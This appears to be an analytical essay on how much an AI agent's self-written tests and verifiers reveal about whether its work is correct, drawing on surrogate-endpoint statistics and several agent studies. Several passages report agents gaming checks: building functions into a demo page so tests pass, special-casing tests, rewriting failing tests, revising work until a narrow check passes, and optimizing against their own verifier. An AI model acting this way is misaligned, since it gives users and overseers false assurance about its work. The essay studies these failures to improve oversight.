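Many teams use a language model to judge the offline answers. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on the old and new versions, it shrinks every effect by the same factor and does little harm. Unequal mistakes are more serious. Suppose the old version gives good answers on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%. The judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers from either version. It recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes the new style. The scores are then:

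- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks makes this wrong estimate more precise without removing its bias. People have to grade a sample of answers from both versions to detect the bias.

#### When to release without a live test

Schultzberg uses the fitted relation to derive a rule with three outcomes: release the change, drop it, or send it to a live test. The release point is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. In the main example, if the team accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change fails to help users, it can release changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by 3.02 or more. The first group makes up 14% of changes and the second 6%, so the other 80% still need a live test, even with a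 true *R*² of 0.6.

Schultzberg also ran the method on real data from the Upworthy archive, a collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected *R*² was only 0.023. A headline would have had to raise the rating by 134 points on a 0-to-100 scale to be released without a live test, so all 183 changes required one under the rule.

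The result is weak evidence about offline tests in general, because Schultzberg knowingly chose a mismatch between how clear a headline is and how tempting it is. It does show that the method can avoid relying on a measurement, however precise, that doesn't predict the outcome.

### Relying on the check hides its failures

Once a team starts releasing changes on the offline score alone, it stops learning whether the score still works. It runs live tests only on changes with middling scores, so it has no comparison data for the released changes, where a mistake would hurt users. Schultzberg proves that the same live-test data is compatible with any failure rate among the released changes, from 0 to 100%.

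A simulation shows how this might happen. In the seventh round of changes, large gains in the offline score stop helping users and begin to hurt them, as might happen if developers had learned what the judge scores highly. The team still releases about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of those released are now harmful, three times the promised maximum. A statistical monitor of the live tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

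A team can remedy this by running the live test on a random sample of the changes that passed. When the simulated team did this for 40% of them, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically between three and four rounds after it began. The sample has to be random because a team that tests only the changes it doubts will learn nothing about the ones it trusts. These audits need not delay the release, since they can run while most users already have the new version. How many audits are worthwhile depends on the product.

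Medicine has the same weakness. Most of the cardiovascular treatments that had succeeded on a surrogate had no later outcome trial, and those that did were not chosen at random.

### A check with no history

The agent in the payment example wrote its imitation provider for one repair. No record exists of earlier repairs that passed against the same imitation and what happened when customers used them, so the imitation's trial-level *R*² is unknown. Running the test a thousand times on this repair would show that the code reliably passes, but it would still give only one data point for estimating *R*².

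The agent can't make up for this with a larger effect, as a drug company sometimes can. A drug may lower the rate of metastasis by 12% or by 40%, and a large enough reduction meets even a demanding threshold. But every successful repair moves a pass-or-fail test from "fail" to "pass", whether the repair is excellent or barely adequate. A history could supply the proportion of passed work that turned out to be right, compared with the proportion of failed work that did.

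Without a history, the agent has to argue from how things work: the provider's documentation describes how it treats repeated keys, the imitation follows the documentation, and the repair sends the right key. Doctors made a similar argument for suppressing premature heartbeats. The agent's argument may be better, because software is easier to inspect than a heart, but it is the same kind of evidence. Buyse and colleagues point out that some of this reasoning is unavoidable even with a validated surrogate, because applying the fitted relation to a new treatment takes a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology, supported by the statistics.

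### Can a whole kind of check be validated?

One reply is that this standard is too strict. Researchers use an established surrogate for a new drug with no history of its own if the drug belongs to a class that has one. In the same way, a developer might validate a kind of check, such as imitations of payment providers that one version of one agent writes from official documentation to test retry code. The developer would collect a few hundred such tasks, withhold the live credentials from the agent, let it build its own checks, and then run the real tests for comparison. The resulting record would apply to new checks of the same kind.

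This reply is sound in principle and offers the best available way to justify trusting checks that agents invent, but it needs a lot of data. When Schultzberg fitted the release rule to 100 past changes and set the maximum risk at 5%, the real risk exceeded that limit in 20% of simulated cases. With 400 past changes, that fell to 6%. An agent's developer could collect that many tasks more easily than a drug company could run that many trials, but the record could be misleading for several reasons.

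**The class may be too broad.** Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes and the offline score predicts nothing within either. The average effect on both measures is −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling the classes gives an *R*² of 0.81, because the score still distinguishes one class from the other. An agent's record could mislead in the same way if it mixed easy and hard tasks. If the agent's work usually passed the check and was right on easy tasks, but failed and was wrong on hard ones, the check would look informative even if it only reflected difficulty. The developer should define the classes before looking at the results and test the relation within each one.

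**The class may contain a hidden group for which the score is a poor predictor.** In another simulation, one change in five came from such a group, and nothing in the records identified it. The estimated *R*² was about right, at 0.34 compared with a true 0.33, but 26% of released changes were harmful, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. For an agent, the hidden group might be repairs that special-case the test. A random audit of passed work could expose them, but dividing the records by task type wouldn't.

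**The record may leave out some of the work.** If a team ran live tests only on changes that had already passed an informal check, its data cover a narrower range. This can make the relation look stronger than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the noise correction removes more variation than the data contain, and a true *R*² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. Agents' records are likely to have similar gaps, since users may try out only the work that looks promising.

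A deeper problem is that a developer can build the record only from tasks where someone can run the real test, but the agent needs its own check on tasks where it can't. The two groups may differ. For example, a provider that offers developers a realistic test account may also have better documentation, which would make imitations of it more accurate. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that any such transfer needs, which is that among cases with the same starting characteristics and the same surrogate result, the true outcome is distributed the same way in the old data and the new. Withholding credentials helps because the agent then behaves as it would when truly blocked, but the providers may still differ.

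**The check itself may vary.** Metastasis-free survival has the same definition in every trial, and Schultzberg's offline score uses the same set of tasks for each change, but an agent writes a new program each time. Two imitations of the same provider can share a label while one ignores repeated keys and the other charges for them. The record then shows how well the agent usually writes such checks, and gives little information about whether it wrote this one well. A developer could make the checks more alike by requiring a fixed template or a shared simulator, though the agent would then no longer really be inventing its own check.

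**The agent may change.** If a new model version or new instructions lead the agent to special-case tests more often, the old record no longer applies. The record also applies only if the agent decides when to stop in the same way as before. Schultzberg warns that teams erode the safety margin if they keep revising a change until its score just clears the threshold, because the changes they release then cluster where the risk is highest. An agent that reruns its test after every edit and stops at the first pass does much the same thing, so a record of checks that agents ran once, on finished work, would not apply to it.

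## How much a passed self-made check tells

The best way to judge a passed check would be to know how often work that passed similar checks on similar tasks was correct. Existing measurements are broader, covering many kinds of task and whatever check the agent chose.

### Grading the first complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues, in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a standard set of command-line problems. The agents used the same harness and differed only in their model. The harness included no instruction to test their work. Each task has an official grading program, but the agents never saw its results.

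Agents usually revise their work after checking it, so a grade for the finished work doesn't show whether the check was right. Luo and colleagues therefore graded the first complete solution the agent could have submitted. In one task, an agent had to finish a computer-checkable proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent found the error by running the proof checker, then corrected the proof and ran the checker again successfully, so the finished proof was right.

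Language models located that solution and labeled the agent's check on it, and the researchers then replayed and graded the solution. Three models labeled each record without seeing the grade. A majority agreed on an answer for 96% of records, and the replay gave a usable grade 98% of the time. The labels are less dependable than the grades. On 20 records that people had reviewed, the three models got every label they assigned right in 77% to 87% of cases.

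Averaged over the ten agents, the results were:

- Agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions.
- Their checks found an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions.
- Their checks found no error in 90.25% of the right solutions.
- When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

Agents rarely skipped the check, but when it passed, the work was correct only about half the time. One reason is that the researchers counted passes on narrow checks, such as confirming only that the required file existed. Users can reasonably trust a pass more if they know the agent tested the program's behavior, though these figures don't show how much more.

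These agents could run their programs and lacked only the official grader. An agent that has to imitate a system it cannot access may do worse.

### What a pass adds

Only about half of the solutions that passed their checks were right, partly because most first solutions were wrong. On average, 31.93% of first solutions were right, or about 319 in every 1,000. The checks would pass about 288 of those 319 (90.25%) and 263 of the 681 wrong ones (38.57%). So 288 of the 551 passing solutions, or 52%, would be right. The measured figure is slightly lower because it is an average of ten separate percentages.

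Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes it possible to repeat this calculation for other starting points. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after a pass = odds before × Pr(pass | right) / Pr(pass | wrong)

A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by 0.9025 / 0.3857, or 2.34. A failed check divides those odds by 0.6143 / 0.0975, or 6.3.

| Chance the work is right before the check | After a pass | After a failure |
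|---|---|---|
| 32% | 52% | 7% |
| 50% | 70% | 14% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 59% |

A failed self-made check is stronger evidence than a passed one. Reviewers of cardiovascular trials reached a similar conclusion about surrogate endpoints, but they had few cases where anyone followed up a failure. Luo and colleagues graded the solutions that failed as well as those that passed, so the figures for agents are more trustworthy on this point.

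The last row shows that a failed check can still mislead. If an agent is right 90% of the time, most of its failed checks are false alarms, so it may be sensible to suspect the test. The agent that rewrote its one failing test of a date pattern was betting that the test was wrong. The 92.65% reliability of a reported error therefore applies to agents whose first solutions are mostly wrong, and it would fall as they improved.

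The table requires a realistic starting probability, such as the agent's past success rate on similar tasks. The agent's own estimate is a poor substitute. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

### Stronger models

The average multiplier of 2.34 hides a pattern. The table shows results for six of the ten models, with each multiplier calculated from that model's own pass rates.

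| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Passed solutions that were right | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | × 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | × 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | × 1.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | × 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | × 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | × 2.1 |

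A solution that passed its own model's check was more likely to be right if the model was stronger, but only because stronger models wrote better solutions to begin with, and their checks added less. The four models that got more than 40% of first solutions right all had multipliers of 2.1 or lower, and the other six had multipliers of 2.4 or higher.

A likely explanation is that weak models make mistakes that any test exposes, such as a crash on startup. A strong model makes fewer of these, so its remaining mistakes are subtle ones that its own tests miss. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the 95.5% figure for an agent that starts at 90% is too high. A multiplier of 1.8 would give 94%, and the true multiplier for such an agent could be lower still, since no agent in the study started near 90%.

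### Passing after revision

Even a check that gives weak evidence can improve the work. When their checks exposed an error, the agents repaired it 49.36% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 31.93% for first complete solutions to 57.34% for finished work. Agents can also learn to check and repair their work better. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a first solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. This raised the final accuracy of three models by 10 to 17 percentage points.

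But repair also changes what a later pass means. If an agent always revises its work until its check passes, all of its finished work has passed, right or wrong. The user then learns nothing from the pass beyond the agent's usual success rate, so the multiplier falls to 1. The figure of 2.34 applies to the first check on a first solution, whereas a user normally hears about the last check on the finished work.

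A later check can also miss mistakes in work the agent did earlier. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built software features in stages, extending their own earlier code each time. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents did not see the results. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed when tested as a whole.

Inherited mistakes were a common cause of failure, present in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. Agents met the next stage's new requirements 22.6% of the time after a failed stage, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. They missed the earlier error about 95% of the time because they rarely retested earlier stages. A new test could pass while the underlying code was still broken. Passing a final check may be stronger evidence in a single, self-contained task.

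*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) used a similar design, with 280 chains of 20 requests each, and found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. Agents completed 51% of the chains on their own, and 59% when an outside message reported that a request had failed and they had one chance to repair it. The message didn't say what was wrong, so where it helped, the agents had been able to fix the mistake but hadn't known there was one.

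Choosing a more relevant test helps only modestly. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 coding runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, its code passed those tests 72% of the time. The rate was 60% when it had run other tests from the project, and the same when it had run only a script of its own, though the script figure is rough because it is based on about 45 runs.

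An agent whose wrong code passes its own test seldom fixes the code later, even with more time, because it has no sign of a mistake. In one harness, 25–34% of the runs that passed a self-test had wrong code, and only 2–6% later reached a correct version.

### What agents' tests contain

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what agents' tests contained. They analyzed 5,000 attempts at the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Six models made 3,000 of these attempts under standard instructions, which recommended testing edge cases but let the model decide how.

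Some models wrote test files for nearly every problem and others for almost none, but how often they wrote tests had little relation to how many problems they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for 83.6% of problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This comparison can't show whether tests help, because the models also differ in general ability.

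The files mostly printed values instead of checking them. An assertion compares a result with a stated expectation and reports a failure if they differ, while a print statement only shows the result. The five models that wrote enough files to compare produced 44,196 print statements that showed values from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one.

Printing is a reasonable way to find out what a program does, but a script that only prints can't fail unless the program crashes, so the agent has to judge for itself whether the output is right. A user who later reads that "the tests passed" can't tell whether the program met an expectation the agent wrote down in advance or the agent just looked at the output and found it plausible. Assertions can be unreliable too, because more than half of each model's assertions required one exact value, and if the agent worked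 that value out incorrectly, the assertion checks for the wrong value.

In the other 2,000 attempts, Chen and colleagues tested whether writing more or fewer tests changes the result. They told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none, then compared each model with its earlier attempts at the same 500 problems.

| Model | New instruction | Problems where test writing changed as instructed | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
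|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of that is probably chance, as each model attempted each problem only once under each instruction. The amount of text the models read and produced changed much more. GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more when it had to write tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% less when it wrote none.

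The experiment supports the conclusion that the mere presence of a new test file is poor evidence that the work is right. It does not show that checking is useless, because an agent that wrote no test file could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code from the command line. A real loss is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 points better. Some of the earlier attempts also used a different version of the harness.

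### Checks written for other agents' work

In all these studies, the agents tested their own work, so the results depend on the quality of both the work and the check. Two other studies isolated the check by having agents write a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects someone else's solutions.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, but no solutions. The tasks involved calling software tools correctly, changing stored data such as customer orders, and repairing code. The researchers then ran the models' verifiers on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions. Of these, 1,566 were right, including many that did the task in an unusual but permitted way. The 3,427 wrong ones included unfinished work, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

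Yin and colleagues first audited the official graders that supplied the right answers. For example, they removed or altered one condition in a grader and confirmed that this changed the verdict on at least one solution. The audit led them to drop 45 of the 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. They dropped 35 of those 37 because the grading software counted skipped tests as passes. If the graders that Luo and colleagues used had similar faults, fewer than 51.52% of the passed solutions were actually right.

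Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of right ones. On average, the models accepted 79.2% of right solutions for tool calls, the easiest kind of task, but only 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for changes to stored data.

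Most of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. In records for nine of the models, these verifiers accounted for 88–96% of wrong rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, roughly 70 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. Such verifiers catch every wrong solution, but their verdicts don't help distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 faulty verifiers to find out what had gone wrong. They chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each fault is.

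In one banking task, the verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. It rejected all nine correct solutions because each used that lookup. The agent had tried to test the verifier on a solution of its own, but it ran out of test runs without seeing a correct solution accepted. In a code-repair task, the verifier rejected any change to files with a certain common name, although the instructions allowed such changes. The agent's test of this verifier succeeded, but the repair it used happened to be in a different file. The verifier then rejected all four correct solutions because each changed a file with the blocked name.

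In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how much the harness matters by running one model, GLM-5.2, in seven existing harnesses and in one they built for writing verifiers, also called Veritas. Their harness gives the agent a list of the evidence the verifier will be able to see, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that each check should be as loose as it can be while still distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones.

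The researchers measured agreement with the official grader on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. On customer-service tasks, the seven existing harnesses scored between 0.16 and 0.73, and Veritas scored 0.79. So the same model can write useful or nearly useless verifiers, depending on the software around it. Without the nine principles, Veritas fell to 0.25. The agent then wrote more conditions, which made the verifier worse by rejecting more correct solutions.

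On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the main error was again rejecting correct work. Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of attempts with a damaged or incomplete result. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and the existing harnesses accepted between 30% and 42%. In one task, verifiers from two other models checked for a guessed exact answer and rejected the reference solution because it didn't match.

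An agent can sometimes build a better check without knowing the answer. One task was to write a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasound readings, and the agent had readings only from an undamaged plate. A verifier from an existing harness checked that the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the center. Veritas's verifier altered the readings to imitate damage at three known points and required the program to find each within 3 cm. The placeholder failed at the first point, and the reference solution found all three. The altered readings were still a stand-in for real damage.

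### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Agents that checked their own work erred mostly by passing wrong solutions, while agents that wrote verifiers for others erred mostly by rejecting right ones. The studies by Luo and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues share four models, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models.

| Model | Right work passed: own | Right work passed: others' | Wrong work passed: own | Wrong work passed: others' |
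|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 67% | 42% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92% | 59% | 51% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 93% | 67% | 46% | 13% |

When Claude Opus 4.8 checks its own work, a pass doubles the odds that the work is correct, compared with about a fourfold increase when it writes a verifier for others' work. For GPT-5.5, the multipliers are 1.8 and 6. A pass on someone else's work is stronger evidence, but the verifiers written for others' work also reject many correct solutions.

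Some of the gap comes from the designs. The studies used different tasks, and Luo and colleagues counted any narrow check with a good result as a pass, while a verifier had to judge the whole solution. The wrong solutions also differed, because Yin and colleagues built theirs, and some were plainly unfinished. An agent's own wrong solution is harder to catch because the agent treated it as complete.

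But the difference may also come from how agents write the two kinds of check. An agent testing its own work can run each test on that work. If a test wrongly rejects the work, the agent sees the failure, investigates and corrects the test, but a test that wrongly accepts the work produces no failure to investigate. Over several rounds, the agent removes the mistakes that make a test too strict and keeps those that make it too lenient. An agent writing a verifier for later use usually has no correct solution to run it on, so overly strict conditions also go unnoticed.

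An arbitrary choice can also determine whether a repair passes a self-made check. Suppose the payment provider accepts the identifying key in either the request's header or its body, but the agent's imitation of the provider checks only the header. The agent's own repair passes because the same agent made both choices and put the key in the header. A colleague's equally good repair fails because it puts the key in the body. Agreement between work and check can also hide a real mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions and found that the check shared an unverified assumption or an error with the code in 28.5% of them.

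Researchers could test this explanation by running an agent's tests for its own work on other correct solutions to the same task. If the tests often rejected those solutions, the agent's arbitrary choices would be part of the reason. Having the work judged by an agent that doesn't know who did it isn't enough to make the judgment reliable. Cuadron and Gupta had models accept or reject finished code without telling them who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

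## When the same agent writes the work and the check

An agent that writes both the work and the check can pass wrong work for two reasons. It may misunderstand the request and put the same mistake into both, and more tests based on that misunderstanding won't fix the problem. Or it may understand the request but revise the work until it passes a check that covers only part of the request. Those revisions can break something the check doesn't cover, and a better understanding of the request won't reveal the damage.

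### One mistake in two places

Suppose the company in the payment example wants no customer to pay twice for an order. The agent takes this to mean that no payment request should be charged twice. It gives each request its own key, reuses the key on every retry, and writes a test that forces a timeout and confirms a single charge. The test passes, but a customer who reloads the page after a timeout creates a new request with a new key and pays again. More timeout tests of the same kind would not catch this error.

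Wang and colleagues found many similar passes when agents built software features in stages. In 239 stages that did not directly follow a failed one, the agent's tests covered every listed requirement and passed, yet the hidden tests failed. The most common cause (54.4%) was faulty logic or a misread specification, and the share due to misreading alone is unknown. In a sample of 60 such stages, the agents had tested the right behavior but accepted the wrong result. For the first wrong result in each stage, the specification stated the correct one outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the starting code implied it in the other 14.

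An agent can also copy a mistake from its code into its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. They collected faulty programs that the models had written and for each task kept the one whose fault was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests either in the conversation where they had produced the faulty program or in a new conversation with only the task description. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone, and all five models did better without the code.

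Tests written from the task description caught more faults, even though there were no more of them and they did not consistently run more of the code. In many cases, they reached the faulty behavior less often than the other tests did. This suggests that their expected results were more often right, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check this directly. Asking the models to reason step by step or to review their own tests didn't help. The models apparently treated the code as the specification once they could read it, since adding the task description improved detection by only about two points over the code alone.

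In a new conversation, the model no longer sees the code, but it has the same habits and may misread the description in the same way again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote 48 versions of a program from one specification. Versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The similarity persisted across different agents and programming languages, and the researchers repeatedly traced the faults to a few weaknesses in the specification. A majority vote among versions still reduced failures considerably, so a second attempt can be useful even if it shares some errors with the first.

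Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the effect. Let *b* be the probability that the agent makes a mistake on a given task and *t* the probability that the check misses it. Averaged over tasks, the probability that a mistake gets through is:

mean(*b*) × mean(*t*) + cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance is positive if the check is more likely to miss mistakes on the tasks where the agent is more likely to make them. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of a mistake (*b*) and a 5% chance that the check misses it (*t*), and half are hard, with *b* = 18% and *t* = 35%. The averages are 10% and 20%, so if *b* and *t* were independent, 2% of tasks would end in an undetected mistake. The actual figure is 3.2%.

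Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a check misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that someone else planted. In the example, these rates are 32% and 20%, a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean the check is independent of the agent. A developer can calculate this ratio for a particular builder and checker, instead of assuming that two agents are independent because they have different names.

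### Preference for one's own output

Agents often print a result and decide by reading it whether it is right. A bias toward their own work can affect that judgment, whereas a test that compares two values applies the same comparison regardless of who wrote the code. Ghanem cites an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognized their own text and rated it more favorably.

The strongest recent models also favor their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested those two models and four others on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models preferred their own output to better work by people, and in research tasks they relied on their first attempts. The tasks came from one organization, so the size of the bias may differ elsewhere.

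Such a preference may arise because the model favors a familiar style or because it makes the same mistake twice. If it left something out because it thought it unimportant, it won't mark the work down for the omission. Hiding who wrote the work could help with favoritism but not with a repeated mistake, and Cuadron and Gupta's judges, who didn't know the author, did barely better than chance. Using a different model may help less over time, because models' errors have become more alike as the models have become more capable, according to work by Goel and colleagues that Ghanem cites.

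### Revising until the check passes

Some passing work is wrong even if the agent never revises it to suit the test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran generated tests on patches that had not been revised to pass them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the passing patches failed the hidden tests. Both models are now old, but these rates provide a baseline for judging how much revision adds to the failure rate.

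A simplified example separates the two effects. Suppose a task has ten required behaviors, and each works in the first draft with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The agent's check covers eight of them and is accurate on all eight.

- A first draft passes if all eight checked behaviors work, which has a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%.
- The two unchecked behaviors both work with probability 0.9², so 81% of the drafts that pass are fully right.

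Suppose the agent repairs each failing draft until it passes. If the repairs leave each of the two unchecked behaviors with a 90% chance of being right, a passing draft still has an 81% chance of being fully right, however many attempts it took. If the repairs lower each behavior's chance to 70%, the passing draft's chance falls to 0.7², or 49%.

For 100 tasks, the results are:

| | Pass the check | Fully right | Pass but wrong |
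|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| Repairs leave unchecked behaviors at 0.9 | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| Repairs lower unchecked behaviors to 0.7 | 100 | 63 | 37 |

The last row combines 43 drafts that passed on the first try, 35 of them right, with 57 that passed after repair, 28 of them right. A user who doesn't know whether a draft was repaired should therefore put its chance of being right at 63%.

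On this task, repeated attempts alone don't make a pass less reliable. A pass becomes less reliable when the repairs damage behaviors that the check doesn't measure. Even these repairs increase the amount of correct work here, because every draft that failed the check was already wrong. But a failed check warns the user that the draft is wrong, and that warning disappears once the agent repairs the draft to pass, even if other errors remain.

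The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, more of the hard tasks also pass after repeated attempts, and a pass on those may be less reliable. The average would then fall even if no repair did any damage.

A repair that makes the test pass could still do damage. Suppose the agent's first version of the retry code fails its test, so the agent adds a rule that blocks a second charge of the same amount to the same customer within ten minutes. The test now passes, but a customer who buys a ticket and then buys another at the same price within ten minutes gets the second one free.

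An agent can also revise the test. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises both code and tests. It sometimes changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or discarded a valid test to suit wrong code, but these cases made up less than 10% of its failures. In most failures, the code passed all of the agent's tests but failed tests that the researchers had held back. Faults that the agent's tests didn't exercise went undetected through every revision, as the two unchecked behaviors do in the example.

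### Building to the test

In the worked example, the damage from 0.9 to 0.7 is invented. Ma and colleagues observed how much an unmeasured requirement can suffer in practice when they asked agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. They ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and gave it one of three levels of access to their 222 tests:

- The agent had no access.
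- The agent could run the tests while working, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, without that warning and with less guidance on how to work.

Agents with access saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not its code. Each model ran three times at each level, for 18 runs in all. The researchers then checked whether four functions of the table (selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving between cells) worked through the library or whether the agent had built them into the demonstration page where the tests ran.

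| Access to tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the library lacked or did not supply a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
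| Without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The agent that scored 161 could have run the tests but never did. In the other 11 runs with access to the tests, each agent passed at least 221, but in 7 of those runs at least one function worked only in the demonstration page. Of the 44 functions examined in the 11 runs, 12 had a library version that the page never used, and 8 had no working library version. Agents without access built incomplete libraries, but the parts they built were real.

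Other unmeasured qualities were also worse in the runs with access. All three Claude runs without access produced a library ready for publication, with 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. None of the six Claude runs with access produced a publication-ready library or test files of its own, even when the library itself was sound.

The study covers only one task, two models and one product, with three runs per condition. The instructions at the two levels of access differed in several ways, so the warning may not explain why Claude did better with it. The tests could reach the library only through a demonstration page, which made this shortcut unusually easy. The researchers also wrote the tests, whereas an agent revising its work to pass its own check can also change the check. Ma and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the problem exists and leave open how common it is.

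### Search pressure

In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested what happens when an agent optimizes against a check over many attempts. Their agent designed machine-learning models and gave reasons for each design, for example that a certain input was important. To check that claim, the verifier removed the input, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. The verifier's score was roughly the average fall across the agent's reasons, so it measured the agent's explanations rather than the quality of its designs.

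The agent searched for designs with a high sum of accuracy and weighted verifier score. To measure how much the verifier score influenced this search, Lee and colleagues first divided its average contribution by the typical variation in accuracy between designs. In their original system, this ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089. The score had so little influence that the absence of cheating in that system was not evidence that the verifier could resist cheating.

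They then raised the weight until the ratio exceeded 40 on two tasks. Because the score is an average, an agent could try to raise it by keeping one safe reason and dropping the weaker ones. The agent didn't do this, even though it cut its lists by 18 to 35% on four of the six tasks when told to state fewer reasons. Lee and colleagues attribute the result largely to their setup. The feedback never mentioned the number of reasons, and the agent made at most 38 proposals in a run, so it had little opportunity to discover this.

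The more worrying result came when the agent could try out the verifier before committing to a design. It could test removing up to four inputs per round, much as a coding agent can run its own tests before reporting. On a credit-scoring task, the share of reasons that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the verifier's score on data held back from the search fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have seen an improvement. On two other tasks, the held-back score fell by about half or more, though results varied widely between runs.

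This evidence is preliminary. The study used one verifier, one model and six tasks, with three runs of each setup. When Lee and colleagues ran an identical setup twice, the second held-back score was 2.71 times as high as the first on one task and 0.61 times as high on another. Part of the fall on the credit task may also come from a scoring rule that applied only to designs with few inputs. But their advice to measure the result on data the agent could not use while searching doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

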